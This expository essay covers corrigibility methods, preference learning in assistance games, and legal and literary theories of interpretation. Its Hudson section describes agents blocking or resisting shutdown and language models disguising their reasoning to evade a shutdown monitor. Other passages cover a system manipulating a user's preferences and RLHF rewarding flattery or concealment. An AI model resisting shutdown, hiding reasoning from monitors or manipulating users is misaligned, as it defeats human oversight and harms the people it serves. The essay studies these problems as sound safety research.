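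A real system would have to learn the five reward functions and would make errors. In a single round, the chance of a safety failure rises at most in proportion to those errors. The guarantee for many rounds is much weaker than Nayebi's summary suggests. It requires the smallest safety margin to exceed 2γ / (1 − γ) times a total that is more than four times the fourth weight. Because that margin is less than the fourth weight, the requirement can be met only if the discount factor γ is below 1/9, which makes a reward two steps away worth less than 1.3% of an immediate one. With γ that low, the upper limit on the chance of failure over ten rounds includes a factor of more than 400 million, so it is useful only if the errors are extremely small compared with the safety margins.

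Tampering is also a problem. Nayebi proves that no program can determine, for every possible agent and environment, whether the agent will ever break the safety conditions, but checking a limited number of steps is feasible.

Hudson (2025), in *Corrigibility Transformation*, changes the objective in a different way. The method first gives the agent a free option to refuse any update to its goal, including a shutdown request. An agent that can refuse at no cost has no reason to spend effort on preventing requests. The method then rewards each action according to how well it would serve the original goal if the agent refused updates, and adds a small bonus, δ, for accepting them:

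New reward = Q(action, refusing updates) + δ if the agent accepts

Suppose a robot gets 10 for reaching a target and loses 1 for each step. The direct route takes four steps, with a 50% chance of a shutdown request after two. A six-step route passes a button that blocks requests. With δ = 0.1, the values are:

| Route and response to requests | Original goal | New reward |
|---|---|---|
| Direct, refuse | 6 | 6 |
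| Direct, accept | 2 | 6.1 |
| Button first, refuse | 4 | 4 |
| Button first, accept | 4 | 4.1 |

The robot now takes the direct route and accepts shutdown. The bonus is the same whether or not a request arrives, so the robot gains nothing by provoking one. It receives the whole reward when it chooses an action, and later rewards don't count, so it has no reason to preserve its goal for the future. This doesn't require the robot to be uncertain about what people want, so even an agent with a thoroughly wrong goal would accept correction.

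Hudson's proof covers goals that place no value on the agent keeping them. The claim that performance doesn't suffer also requires each action to have the same effects whichever goal the agent has. The agent must be able to predict how well each action would serve the original goal, and developers must succeed in training it to pursue the new reward.

In simple grid simulations, agents trained with the transformed goals accepted correction, while agents given standard training did not. Adding a version of these goals to language models' prompts greatly reduced how often the models disguised their reasoning to avoid a monitor that could shut them down.

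The agent must also lose reward for interfering with the update channel. In Carey's example, where an assistant gains from reusing the button's hardware, an agent with Hudson's reward would still dismantle the button because that serves the original goal. Hudson also relies on the original goal to give the agent a reason to keep people informed enough to know when a correction is needed. If it doesn't, the people responsible for the agent may see no need to correct it, even if it would accept any correction.

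## Objectives that take shape during the interaction

A correction is evidence about θ only if the person has a θ. In the standard assistance game, the person always has one, because θ is drawn before the first move and stays fixed. The person who hasn't decided on a cake filling doesn't have a fixed θ, and experiments suggest that people with ready answers may not have one either.

### Answers that depend on the question

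In 1971, the psychologists Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic asked people about pairs of bets in two ways. One bet offered a high chance of a small win, and the other a low chance of a large one. For example, the safer bet might give a 99% chance of winning $4 and a 1% chance of losing $1, and the riskier one a 33% chance of winning $16 and a 67% chance of losing $2. These two bets pay almost the same on average, $3.95 and $3.94.

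Participants first chose which bet they would rather play. Later they named the lowest price at which they would sell each one. Of the 173 participants, 127 put a higher price on the riskier bet every time they had chosen the safer one. Few participants did the opposite, choosing the riskier bet but putting a higher price on the safer one, whereas random mistakes would produce reversals in both directions. A common explanation is that people start from the amount they could win when naming a price, but pay more attention to the odds when choosing.

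Slovic's 1995 article *The Construction of Preference* argues that people often form a preference only when asked for it, and that how they are asked affects the result. This is a problem for an assistant that combines different kinds of evidence about a person's objective θ. People's choices between two bets can point to one ranking and the prices they put on them to the opposite one, so what the assistant learns depends on which question it asks more often.

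The economist Charles Plott defended stable preferences in 1996 with his discovered preference hypothesis, which holds that people have consistent preferences but need practice, feedback and real incentives to find out what they are. Incentives alone are not enough, since Lichtenstein and Slovic found the same reversals among gamblers playing for real money in a Las Vegas casino. Practice may matter more, so the defence is more plausible for cake, which people eat often, than for a choice of career, which most people make only a few times.

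### People who are still finding out what they like

If Plott is right, θ exists but the person doesn't know it yet. *The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit* (Chan, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2019) models this situation with a standard problem named after slot machines. A player repeatedly chooses among several options, called arms, that pay out at unknown rates, and has to divide her turns between trying new arms and using the best one so far.

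In each round of the assistive version, the person suggests an arm, and the robot pulls that arm or another. The person then sees which arm the robot pulled and how much reward that arm gave, but the robot never sees the reward.

Suppose a person asks a robot for a cake every week and always chooses the filling that has done best so far. She knows that jam pleases her half the time, but she has never tried lemon, which would please her 80% of the time. When she tries lemon once, there is a 20% chance that it disappoints her and she goes back to jam. A robot that assumes she already knows her own taste then treats every further request for jam as evidence against lemon. Chan and colleagues prove that such a pair can stay with the worse option forever.

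A robot that accounts for the fact that she is still learning which fillings she likes can serve lemon less and less often, and otherwise serve the filling she has requested most often. The loss per cake then falls towards zero, as long as she most often requests the filling that has pleased her most on average.

A person who learns well on her own isn't always the easiest to help. Suppose someone asks for the same cake filling after a good cake and a different one after a bad cake. Without help, she keeps returning to fillings she dislikes. But each request shows whether she liked the last cake, so a robot helping her knows as much about past rewards as she does and can, in theory, do as well as the best possible learner.

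The amount of information in her requests also limits how accurately any robot can choose. If a robot choosing among N options picks a wrong one with probability f, the requests so far must carry at least (1 − f) log₂ N − 1 bits of information about which option is best. For four options and an error rate of 10%, the minimum is 0.8 bits.

Chan and colleagues trained robots to help simulated people over 50 rounds with four options. The table shows how much each robot changed the total reward, compared with the person acting alone:

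| How the simulated person chose | Robot with the right model of her learning | Robot that assumed she knew her preferences |
|---|---|---|
| Best option so far, with occasional random tries | +2.13 | −3.95 |
| Same again after a win, switch after a loss | +3.75 | −1.97 |
| Each option as often as she thought it was the best | +0.60 | −0.19 |
| Options with high estimates or high uncertainty | +2.43 | +1.28 |
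| Near-optimal learning | −0.71 | −1.50 |

The near-optimal learner had little to gain, and the small loss came from the robot's imperfect training. In the first three rows, a robot with the wrong assumption was worse than no robot.

These simulated people all followed simple algorithms, and their environment did not change from one round to the next. *Risk-Averse Biased Human Policies in Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit Settings* (2021) makes the models slightly more realistic by letting the robot observe how much each option's rewards vary, which matters to people who dislike risk.

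### A list of goals that grows and shrinks

Unlike the player in a bandit problem, someone planning a cake doesn't start with a complete list of options. *Flexible Agent Alignment with Goal Inference from Open-Ended Dialog* (Ma, Qu and colleagues, 2025) therefore replaces the fixed θ with a set of goals written as sentences. In its open-universe assistance game, the number and content of the goals can change at every step. A person might begin with "buy cake ingredients", narrow this to "vanilla cake for 12", and add "no dairy" after the assistant asks a question.

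The reward is the number of current goals the assistant has satisfied. Counting goals avoids setting a weight for each one, but it makes them all equally important. If the person wants no dairy and a particular brand of flour, a cart with butter and the right flour scores the same as a dairy-free cart with the wrong flour, even if dairy would make a guest ill.

Nobody can calculate exact probabilities over every sentence a person might have in mind. Ma and colleagues offer an approximation called GOOD (Goals from Open-ended Dialogue), which uses language models for each step:

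1. After an exchange with the person, a model proposes new lists of goals. Some are vague and some specific, and they can include things she hasn't mentioned but probably wants.
2. A model removes lists that no longer fit the conversation. One placeholder, which stands for "something else", always stays.
3. A model compares pairs of lists and picks the one that better matches what she has said.
4. A model chooses the next actions. It can shop for lists that have done well in the comparisons, or ask about the others.

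In the third step, the winner of a comparison gets two points for winning and the loser two points for losing. If both lists seem equally likely, each gets one winning point, and if both seem equally unlikely, each gets one losing point. GOOD then estimates how well a list represents the person's goals as

(winning points + 1) / (all points + 2)

This is the average of a Beta distribution, a standard way to represent uncertainty about a success rate. GOOD acts on a list if the average is at least 0.85 and the variance at most 0.02. Suppose the list "vanilla cake for 12, no dairy" wins three comparisons and loses none. Its average is 7/8, or 0.875, and it passes. If it also loses one, it needs eight wins to pass.

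A single loss can raise the variance, but the variance tends to shrink as comparisons accumulate, even if the person has said nothing new. It therefore measures how consistently the language model ranks the lists, and can be small when the person has revealed very little. A simpler version of GOOD skips the comparisons and prompts a model for the most likely list.

### What GOOD's tests measured

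Ma and colleagues tested both versions in three domains: grocery shopping, a simulated household robot, and coding, which included writing new Python functions and repairing existing software. One baseline assistant chose its actions using the whole conversation, and the other used only a summary. In each domain, at least one configuration of GOOD matched or beat both baselines on the finished task, at a slightly higher cost per round.

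Language models did most of the scoring. In a smaller study, human raters and a model judge scored the same carts and robot actions out of 100:

| | Whole conversation, no goal lists | GOOD with comparisons | GOOD without comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grocery carts, human raters | 65 | 75 | 77 |
| Grocery carts, model judge | 76 | 82 | 84 |
| Robot actions, human raters | 44 | 63 | 62 |
| Robot actions, model judge | 29 | 76 | 48 |

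The human scores are good evidence that keeping a list of goals helps. They don't show that the comparisons add much, although the model judge strongly preferred them in the robot tasks. Ma and colleagues report correlations of 0.99 and 0.85 between the human and model scores, but correlating the averages in the table gives exactly these values, so each correlation is based on three points.

A separate test with 30 multiple-choice questions shows that pairwise comparison helps when the right answer is already among the candidates. In that case, it always found the answer, while asking for the most likely candidate succeeded about 60% of the time. When a model had to generate the candidates itself, pairwise comparison was right only 33% of the time, slightly less often than a model that answered the question directly. GOOD can rank goals well, but only if the right one has been proposed. The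 "something else" placeholder keeps the assistant from ruling out an unlisted goal but doesn't supply that goal.

The simulated users also had fixed preferences. One of them, Zoe, is a marketing manager who is allergic to nuts and whose favourite cake is lemon drizzle. Her instructions are not to reveal her preferences too quickly. Only the assistant's picture of her changes during the conversation. The tests therefore measure how well GOOD uncovers preferences that somebody has already written down. They don't show whether it can help a person who has yet to form them.

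### Keeping options open

An assistant could also help without working out what the person wants. *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* (2024) trains assistants to increase a person's empowerment, which is the influence that her actions have on what happens later. The measure is the mutual information between her action a and a future state s⁺, given the current state s:

I(a; s⁺ | s) = E[log (P(s⁺ | s, a) / P(s⁺ | s))]

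Suppose the undecided cook is equally likely to reach for lemons or jam. If the kitchen has both, her action determines which cake she gets, and the measure is one bit. If there are no lemons, she gets a jam cake either way, and the measure is zero. An assistant that buys lemons therefore raises the measure from zero to one bit without knowing which filling she will choose.

The paper calls this quantity effective empowerment because it depends on how the person actually behaves, not on everything she could do. As she makes up her mind, the lemons' value falls to 0.47 bits when she reaches for jam 90% of the time, and to nothing if she always takes jam. This may seem sensible, since she no longer needs lemons, but it also means the assistant scores higher when she stays undecided.

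The method estimates the measure in larger environments by learning two predictions of the future, one that uses the person's action and one that ignores it. The assistant's reward is the difference between them. A theorem shows that, with a long enough horizon, the square root of total effective empowerment is at most β/e times the person's average reward (e ≈ 2.72), so raising empowerment raises a guaranteed minimum for her reward. The proof assumes that she is noisily rational, that she can eventually reach every state, and that her possible goals are spread evenly over all states. Real goals are not spread evenly, because hardly anyone wants some of the possible states.

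In a grid where an assistant can move obstacles out of a person's way, the method did about as well as an earlier empowerment method with two obstacles and much better with more. The other test was Overcooked, a cooperative cooking game, with a simulated partner that imitated human players:

| Kitchen | Empowerment | Inferred reward | Earlier empowerment method | Random actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
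| Asymmetric advantages | 72.0 | 60.3 | 36.7 | 59.4 |
| Coordination ring | 8.4 | 6.0 | 5.7 | 6.0 |
| Cramped room | 91.3 | 39.2 | 5.1 | 69.3 |

The new method did best in every kitchen. This is only weak evidence against inferring rewards in general, because the version tested here did no better than random actions in two of the three kitchens. In one game, the new assistant followed its partner's lead instead of finishing the quicker dish. It waited for the partner to put an onion in an empty pot and then added another, although a second pot was nearly full.

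The paper acknowledges that empowerment can conflict with what people want. A family that has a child gives up many possible holidays, but an assistant should not discourage them from having the child. People often achieve a goal by giving up other options, so an assistant that only protects their options will eventually hinder them.

### Help that changes what people want

A robot that serves lemon cake to somebody who has never tried it may help her discover a taste she already had or give her a new one. Chan and colleagues treat the serving purely as information because their model assumes that her true rewards never change. If trying things can change what she likes, the serving is a form of influence. Her later requests for lemon would look the same either way.

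Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, study this by letting θ change from step to step, partly in response to the assistant's actions. In their main example, a system can show Bob conspiracy theories. He scores the first showing −100, but it turns him into a conspiracy theorist, and he scores each later showing +100. If showing him nothing scores 0, converting him earns the system −100 + 9 × 100 = 800 over ten steps. A system that maximizes the sum of Bob's scores at each step will therefore convert him whenever it plans at least three steps ahead.

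Judging everything by Bob's original wishes would protect him here, but if he starts out as a conspiracy theorist, the system will keep him one. If he loses interest, it will bring him back. In another example, which Carroll and colleagues adapt from the philosopher Derek Parfit, Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, but he would hate being one. A system that serves his initial ambition pushes him into poetry and keeps him there, however miserable he becomes.

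Carroll and colleagues compare eight standards an assistant could follow:

| Standard | Whose judgment counts | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time | The person at each moment | Can reward making her easier to please |
| Final | The person at the end | Ignores her earlier objections |
| Initial | The person at the start | Can lock in her first preferences |
| Natural shifts | The person as she would have developed without the system | Gives up on helping her improve on that |
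| Constrained real-time | The person at each moment, if the system leaves her development unchanged | Often allows little more than inaction |
| Myopic | The person now, one step ahead | Still allows some influence, such as clickbait |
| Privileged | One version of her that the designer selects | Requires the designer to defend the selection |
| Unambiguous benefit | Every version of her that could arise | Often allows nothing but inaction |

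The paper likens the usual practice of RLHF to the "final" standard, because raters judge an answer after reading it. A model can then gain by persuading the rater through flattery or hiding information. Recommender systems that maximise clicks over time are closer to the "real-time" standard.

Unambiguous benefit is the most cautious of the eight. It permits a policy only if the policy scores at least as high as doing nothing under every reward function the person could come to have. For example, the assistant may introduce her to lemon cake if that is worth +1 by her present taste and +3 by the taste she would acquire, but not to very expensive chocolate if that is worth −2 by her present taste and +5 by the acquired one. In Bob's case, it permits only doing nothing.

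The new Bob's judgment may still count even though the system produced it. The numbers in the example would also fit a reluctant beginner whose coach turns her into a keen runner, and most people would trust her later judgment. Carroll and colleagues conclude that the mathematics sometimes can't determine the right standard. In those cases, somebody has to decide which kinds of influence are legitimate.

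The examples Carroll and colleagues give are tiny, and they show that each standard can fail but not how often it would. The standards fail even though the examples assume that the assistant knows every possible θ and how each action would change it, so better inference would not remove the difficulty. A real assistant would know much less. Carroll and colleagues remain cautiously optimistic, since people manage to help friends whose wishes change even without a theory of how to do it.

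### Values that have no common scale

Even someone whose values never change may not have a single θ. When we discussed conflicting goals earlier, we assumed that θ could be a trade-off, such as how many euros better chocolate is worth, but for some values there may be no such number.

Suppose the person can't decide between her grandmother's cake, which keeps a family tradition, and a cake that every guest can eat. If she valued the two equally, a one-euro discount on the first would make her prefer it. If she still can't decide after the discount, she didn't value them equally. Assuming that she prefers a lower price and that her indecision reflects her values, no pair of numbers can represent how she values the two cakes. Philosophers call such options incomparable.

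Spizzirri (2026), in *The Specification Trap*, builds on the philosopher Isaiah Berlin's claim that values such as liberty, equality and mercy have no common measure. If Berlin is right, a reward function, which puts every outcome on one scale, must weight the values arbitrarily, change its ranking with the context, or leave some of them out. Spizzirri applies this to assistance games, arguing that assuming a person has a utility function is already a claim about her values, and that gathering more data within that assumption doesn't test it. Tan Zhi-Xuan and colleagues likewise object in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) that utility functions neglect values that may be incommensurable.

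One reply is to change the model of preference. In *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025) point out that developers usually make raters pick one of two answers, without letting them say that they can't compare the two. A rater who can't compare them may choose differently when shown the same pair again, and Benavoli and colleagues prove that she will then look irrational to the assistant.

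An assistant that uses the Boltzmann rule would misread her hesitation. If she picks each cake half the time, the assistant fits equal rewards to them and predicts that a small discount on one will decide her choice. It could also explain her choices by setting β to zero, which would mean that her decisions contain no information about what she wants. In the off-switch game, an assistant has less reason to defer to a person whose decisions look random, so this misreading could also weaken her control over the assistant.

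A standard way to model incomplete preferences is to use a set of reward functions and count one option as better only if every function scores it higher. In the earlier shopping example, butter scored 3 for taste and 1 for price, and margarine scored 1 and 2, so averaging favoured butter. But if the shopper cares about both taste and price and has no fixed trade-off between them, averaging imposes one. The assistant can then conclude only that neither spread is better than the other, though a third that scored 4 and 3 would be better than both.

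Spizzirri replies that this postpones the problem. The assistant still has to buy something, so it must use a hidden weighting, choose arbitrarily or ask a person every time. Spizzirri is right that a better representation doesn't make the decision. But an arbitrary choice between incomparable options isn't necessarily a failure of alignment, because there is no correct ranking to violate. Who makes the choice matters more. The assistant can discard the options that are worse on every count and leave the rest to the person, who may form a preference only by choosing.

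That works for a cake but not for Spizzirri's example of a content moderation system, which has to balance free expression, safety, cultural sensitivity and accuracy in more cases than any person could review. Such a system needs a rule for conflicts before they arise, and that rule will also leave some cases unresolved.

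## How courts and readers complete a text

Content moderation rules, like statutes and contracts, are written before the cases arise, and someone other than the writer has to apply them. Lawyers and literary theorists have long disagreed about whether an interpreter finds a meaning already in the text or helps to make one. The same question arises when an assistant completes an unfinished objective.

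### What contracts leave out

A complete contract would settle what each side owes in every possible situation, but people can rarely write one. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield point out that even a promise to deliver 100 pounds of peas next Tuesday for $200 doesn't excuse the seller if a hurricane destroys the crop, or the buyer if the peas arrive rotten.

Some gaps in contracts are oversights, but parties leave others on purpose. Working out a term for an unlikely event may take more effort than the term is worth, and a term is of little use if no court could verify the facts it depends on. Parties who expect to know more later may plan to renegotiate then, or to let a judge decide. A party may also keep quiet about a problem because raising it would reveal information that weakens her bargaining position.

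A contract sometimes works better without a term that would be easy to write. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield give an example from the economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom. A teacher whose pay depends on test scores will spend more time on test preparation and less on creative problem-solving, which is harder to measure. A fixed salary avoids this incentive.

Courts fill gaps with implied terms, obligations the parties never wrote down but the law treats as part of their agreement. Suppose an employer pays a worker for each box she carries across a room, and one day there is a vase in her path. Her contract doesn't mention the vase, but she walks around it. If she broke it, she might have to pay for it, lose her job or feel ashamed. A robot with the same reward per box would ignore the vase. The worker can also tell which obligations nobody would read into the contract, such as finishing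 the job after the employer has locked her out. Both sides are willing to sign an incomplete contract because they expect a neutral process to fill the gaps.

Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield conjecture that any robust solution to AI alignment will need a similar resource outside the reward function. They think programming a community's norms into the machine is as impossible as writing a complete contract, so the assistant would have to predict how the community would judge an action in its context and count predicted disapproval as a loss. For example, if the boxes hold equipment for trauma patients, nobody may care about the vase, unless the patients consider it sacred and believe that breaking it will anger the gods. In an example from Stanczak and colleagues, a language model that can't predict such judgments might recommend a bar for the evening in a region that prohibits alcohol.

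Many implied terms are only defaults, which the parties can replace by writing something else. This partly answers the common worry that a judge may impose a bargain the parties never made. Some defaults also encourage people to speak up. In the English case *Hadley v Baxendale* (1854), a carrier was late delivering a mill's broken crankshaft. The court didn't make the carrier pay for the mill's lost profits because, on its view of the facts, nobody had told the carrier that the mill would stand idle. Ian Ayres and Robert Gertner argued in *Filling Gaps in Incomplete Contracts* (1989) that such a rule gives the better-informed side a reason to share what it knows. Similarly, if a shopping assistant says it will assume there are no allergies unless told otherwise, the user has a reason to mention the guest who can't eat nuts, but also bears the risk of forgetting.

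The worker avoids the vase partly because other people can punish her, which weakens the comparison with machines. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield accept that fines and lost business are hard to transfer to a machine, but reply that people also internalise penalties. Even very young children spontaneously criticise others for breaking the arbitrary rules of a game they have just learned, and a designer could build something similar into a machine. The assistant's behaviour would then be no better than its predictions of what people would condemn allowed. It would also need a way to decide what to do when the person it works for disagrees with her community, because learning a group's norms is a different task from learning one person's preferences.

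### No vehicles in the park

In *Positivism and the Separation of Law and Morals* (1958), the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart imagined a rule that bans vehicles from a public park. It plainly bans cars, but it is less clear whether it bans bicycles, roller skates, toy cars or aeroplanes. Hart concluded that a general word has a core of settled meaning surrounded by a "penumbra" of debatable cases. Logic can't settle these cases, because a judge would first have to know whether roller skates, for example, count as vehicles under the rule, so someone has to decide and take responsibility for the decision.

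Hart later called this feature the open texture of law, borrowing a term that the philosopher Friedrich Waismann had used in 1945. As Shapiro and Roberts (2019) explain in *Open Texture and Analyticity*, a word has open texture in Waismann's sense if there could be an object for which neither the word's established use nor the facts determine whether the word applies. Suppose the cat next door grew to a gigantic size, or came back to life after dying. Nothing English speakers have said or done so far settles whether it would still be a cat.

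Waismann distinguished open texture from vagueness. People can make a vague word like "tall" more precise by agreeing on a height, such as 1.835 metres, but they can't remove open texture the same way because they don't know where the next doubt will come from. "Mother" seemed clear enough until technology made it possible for one woman to provide the egg and another to carry the child.

Many philosophers think that words like "gold" are exceptions, because scientists can discover what gold is and so settle every future case. Shapiro and Roberts reply that the right way to classify things depends on the purpose of classifying them. A cook groups tomatoes with lettuce, while a biologist groups them with oranges. Even if "gold" is an exception, "vehicle" would not be, because vehicles are artefacts and not a natural kind.

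*Wittgenstein and Waismann's open texture* argues that Waismann doesn't adequately separate questions about meaning from questions about knowledge. The distinction matters to an assistant because investigating a question helps only if it already has an answer.

Hart was less concerned with language than Waismann was. According to *H. L. A. Hart and the "Open Texture" of Language*, he was mainly making a policy argument, that officials should apply rules in a way that requires discretion. In *The Concept of Law* (1961), he explains that rule-makers can't foresee every combination of circumstances, so their aims are partly unsettled too. Like the person who hasn't decided on a cake filling, a council that banned cars to keep the park quiet may never have considered how much quiet it would give up for a child in an electric toy car. When the child arrives, somebody has to choose between quiet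 and the child's enjoyment, and that choice makes the council's original aim more definite.

### What the rule is for

Fuller (1958), in *Positivism and Fidelity to Law*, challenged Hart's account of the clear cases, where it seemed safest. He imagined local patriots who want to put a working Second World War truck on a pedestal in the park as a memorial. It is as much a vehicle as any other truck, but it isn't obvious that the rule against vehicles bans it. Fuller argued that we exclude ordinary cars without hesitation only because they would defeat any purpose the rule is likely to have, whether quiet or safety. Schauer (2008), in *A Critical Guide to Vehicles in the Park*, notes that Fuller was responding to almost offhand remarks by Hart, which Fuller took to mean that the ordinary meaning of individual words determines the clear cases.

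In another of Fuller's examples, a statute imposes a five-dollar fine for sleeping in a railway station. At three in the morning, the police arrest a passenger who has dozed off sitting upright while waiting for a delayed train. They also arrest a man who has settled down with a blanket and pillow but hasn't yet fallen asleep. Only the passenger was asleep, but the statute is evidently aimed at people like the other man.

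Fuller also asks what "improvements" means in the unfinished sentence "All improvements must be promptly reported to". If the sentence ends with "the head nurse", the improvements are probably in patients' health. If it ends with "the Town Planning Authority", they are probably buildings. To interpret the word, a reader has to ask what the rule could be for, which takes some knowledge of hospitals or towns.

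Fuller recognised that judges can take a statute's purpose too far. He imagined a judge who reasons that a ban on selling absinthe is meant to promote health, and who believes absinthe is healthy. The judge concludes that the statute requires everyone to sell and drink it. Fuller answered that a statute has a structure, which comes partly from its relation to other rules, and that judges may not go beyond it. He admitted that the limits of this structure are unclear. Within them, he thought, judges inevitably help to create the meaning they are trying to discern, because they are trying to make the statute a coherent whole.

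In the introduction to *Essays in Jurisprudence and Philosophy* (1983), Hart conceded that a rule's obvious purpose can settle a case that the words leave open, and can give words a different meaning from the one they have elsewhere. Fuller had made the stronger claim that a rule's language alone could never determine a legal outcome, according to the abstract of Schauer's article. A reviewer of the article for Jotwell, which publishes reviews of legal scholarship, started out convinced that Hart was right but ended up siding with Fuller. The truck example is good evidence that purpose can change the result when the words seem clear, but weaker evidence that words are never enough, since most drivers can obey a "no vehicles" sign without knowing why the council put it up.

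Ronald Dworkin, in *Law's Empire* (1986), argued that judges should interpret a statute in light of the whole legal system. Among the readings that fit past statutes and decisions well enough, they should choose the one that gives the law its best moral justification. One of his examples is *Riggs v. Palmer*, an 1889 New York case in which a grandson had poisoned his grandfather to inherit under his will. The statute on wills made no exception for murderers, but the court refused to let him inherit, relying on the principle that nobody should profit from their own wrong. Dworkin thought this principle was already part of the law, so the court hadn't invented the exception.

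Critics reply that when two readings fit equally well, the judge's own moral views decide the case, which is the discretion that Hart described. Dworkin thought such ties would be rare in a developed legal system. He also argued that disagreement over which reading is best doesn't show that there is no best one. Even if there is one, nobody can look it up to check the judge's decision, so the judge can only defend the decision with reasons, which other judges may reject.

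### Authors, readers and gaps

Dworkin compared judges to novelists writing a book together, each adding a chapter and trying to make the whole book as good as possible. Literary theorists had already been arguing about how much authority to give an author's intentions.

In *Validity in Interpretation* (1967), E. D. Hirsch held that a text means what its author intended to convey by its words. He distinguished this meaning, which stays the same, from the text's significance, its relation to a reader's own concerns, which can change. On his account, an author who means a type of thing also means instances of it that she has never come across, so her meaning can include more than she consciously had in mind. Hirsch argued that readers who give up the author's intention as a standard have no principled way to choose between readings that the words allow.

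W. K. Wimsatt and Monroe Beardsley had rejected that standard in *The Intentional Fallacy* (1946), arguing that an author's intention is neither available nor desirable as a measure of a poem's success. Hirsch replied that interpreters don't need to be certain, because they can weigh evidence about the author, the genre and the language of the time and choose the most probable reading. In his view, a private intention that the words can't convey isn't part of the meaning.

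Hans-Georg Gadamer argues in *Truth and Method* (1960) that applying a text is part of understanding it, not a later step. Understanding a law, for example, includes working out what it requires in the case at hand. *Principles Do Not Apply Themselves* (Razeghi, 2026) explains this approach, which belongs to hermeneutics, the theory of interpretation. Readers bring expectations from their own culture and language, and the text can change those expectations. They interpret each part in light of the whole, then revise their view of the whole as they understand the parts better.

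Hirsch objected that if a text's meaning shifts from reader to reader, there is nothing for an interpretation to get wrong. But Gadamer didn't think readers could make a text mean whatever they liked, because they have to test their expectations against it, and those expectations can turn out to be wrong. This test rules out careless readings, though it may not settle a dispute between two careful readers.

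Wolfgang Iser gave readers a more limited role. In *The Act of Reading* (1976), he describes gaps that a text leaves for its readers to fill. For example, a novel might break off one scene and begin another, leaving the reader to work out how they are connected. He had earlier compared readers to two people looking at the same stars, one of whom sees a plough and the other a dipper, because the text is fixed but readers can connect its parts in different ways.

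Stanley Fish argued in 1981 that readers' assumptions determine even which parts of a text they see as fixed, so the text by itself can't set any limits. Iser replied that an interpretation must be an interpretation of something, and that the words are there before anyone interprets them. The words do come first, but they limit different readers in the same way only if the readers share enough conventions. People reading a rule posted in a park usually share enough of them, but a machine may not.

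### Comparing these accounts with the assistance game

Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield themselves compare contracts to reward functions, and Razeghi connects Gadamer's ideas to the principles that developers give AI systems. Hart, Fuller, Dworkin, Hirsch and Iser wrote about law and literature, so comparing their accounts with the assistance game extends them to a case they didn't discuss.

| Account | What is incomplete? | Who completes it? | What makes a completion correct? | Does completion end? |
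|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contract law | The written terms | Courts and shared norms | It follows from the agreement and its setting | For one dispute, but new events can reopen it |
| Hart | The rule in unclear cases, and the aim behind it | An official | There may be no single correct answer | No |
| Fuller | The words, without their purpose | A judge | It serves the purpose within the rule's structure | No |
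| Dworkin | What earlier law says explicitly about the case | A judge | It best fits and justifies the law as a whole | No, because each decision adds to the law |
| Hirsch | The reader's knowledge of the meaning | The reader, by recovering it | It matches what the author intended | In principle |
| Gadamer | The reader's understanding | The reader, in dialogue with the text | It holds up against the text and tradition | No |
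| Iser | Connections within the text | The reader | It stays within the limits of the text | For one reading, but others can differ |
| Standard assistance game | The assistant's knowledge of θ | The assistant, with the person's help | It matches θ | Yes, if the assistant learns θ |

The standard assistance game is closest to Hirsch's view. Like an author's intention, θ is already fixed and known only to its owner, so an interpreter can be wrong about it. Bayes' rule also makes precise Hirsch's advice to weigh the evidence and choose the most probable reading.

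But an author is usually absent when somebody reads her book, whereas the person in the game stays to the end. She can answer questions, correct mistakes and choose actions that inform the assistant.

A reader with only a text is more like the robot that uses inverse reward design, which couldn't tell from Alice's written reward what she thought about lava. Fuller's reader can get further with "improvements" because she already knows something about hospitals, which in the game's terms means she has a better prior. The norms that Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield want an assistant to consult could supply some of this knowledge, though they would not simply be evidence of one person's wishes.

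Hart's difficulty remains even when the author is present. In the game, θ already contains an answer for every future case. Waismann denied that our concepts are complete in this way, and Hart said the same of our aims. If they are right, a person asked about a new case sometimes has to decide, because she has no existing preference to report.

If θ is defined as whatever the person would say if asked, the definition must also specify the right way of asking, which the game doesn't provide. Her answer may depend on how the assistant asks, as it did for the people who chose one bet and put a higher price on the other. Stanczak and colleagues see unfinished objectives partly as an opportunity for the people affected to help shape what AI systems do. But when more people help complete an objective, they may disagree about the result.

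### The park rule with and without someone to ask

Suppose a machine controls the gate to the park and can telephone the official who wrote the rule. A child arrives in an electric toy car, which is quiet but could run into people. The machine assigns equal probability to the official having wanted quiet and having wanted safety. Letting the child in is worth +4 if the official wanted quiet and −6 if she wanted safety, and turning the child away is worth 0.

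If the machine doesn't ask the official, it should turn the child away, because letting the child in is worth 0.5 × 4 − 0.5 × 6 = −1 on average. If it calls her first, it lets the child in only when she wanted quiet, which is worth 0.5 × 4 = 2 on average. So the call is worth up to 2, minus the burden of interrupting her. If she says she was worried about people getting hurt, her answer also helps the machine decide about bicycles and roller skates. If it misapplies her answer to a skateboard, she can correct it.

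The patriots arrive with their truck. The official has never thought about memorials, but after a moment she tells the machine to let the truck in. In the standard game, her answer is evidence of a θ she already had. But if she made up her mind during the call, she did something closer to changing the rule.

The difference would matter if the machine had turned away a similar memorial the week before. That was a mistake if the official was reporting an existing preference, but if she was making a new decision, there was no right answer last week. Her answer doesn't show which happened, because she would say the same thing in both cases.

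A court usually has nobody to ask what a rule was meant to cover. The council members who passed it may have had different aims, and some may have died. Even if they are available, American courts generally give little weight to what legislators say about a statute after they have passed it. One reason is that the public has to rely on the rule as published. Hart argues in *Formalism and Rule-Scepticism*, a chapter of *The Concept of Law*, that law depends on general standards that large numbers of people can understand without further direction. A private answer to the gatekeeper would not tell other visitors what the rule requires of them.

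So the court has to decide about the toy car without the information that was worth 2 to the machine. A judge following Hart would weigh the child's enjoyment against the peace of the park. A judge following Fuller would ask what problem the rule was meant to solve and how it relates to the park's other rules. A judge following Dworkin would also look at how the law treats similar cases elsewhere. Hirsch would require evidence of the type of thing the council meant to ban, while Iser would allow any reading the wording can support. Gadamer would expect the judge to understand the rule better by applying it to the toy car.

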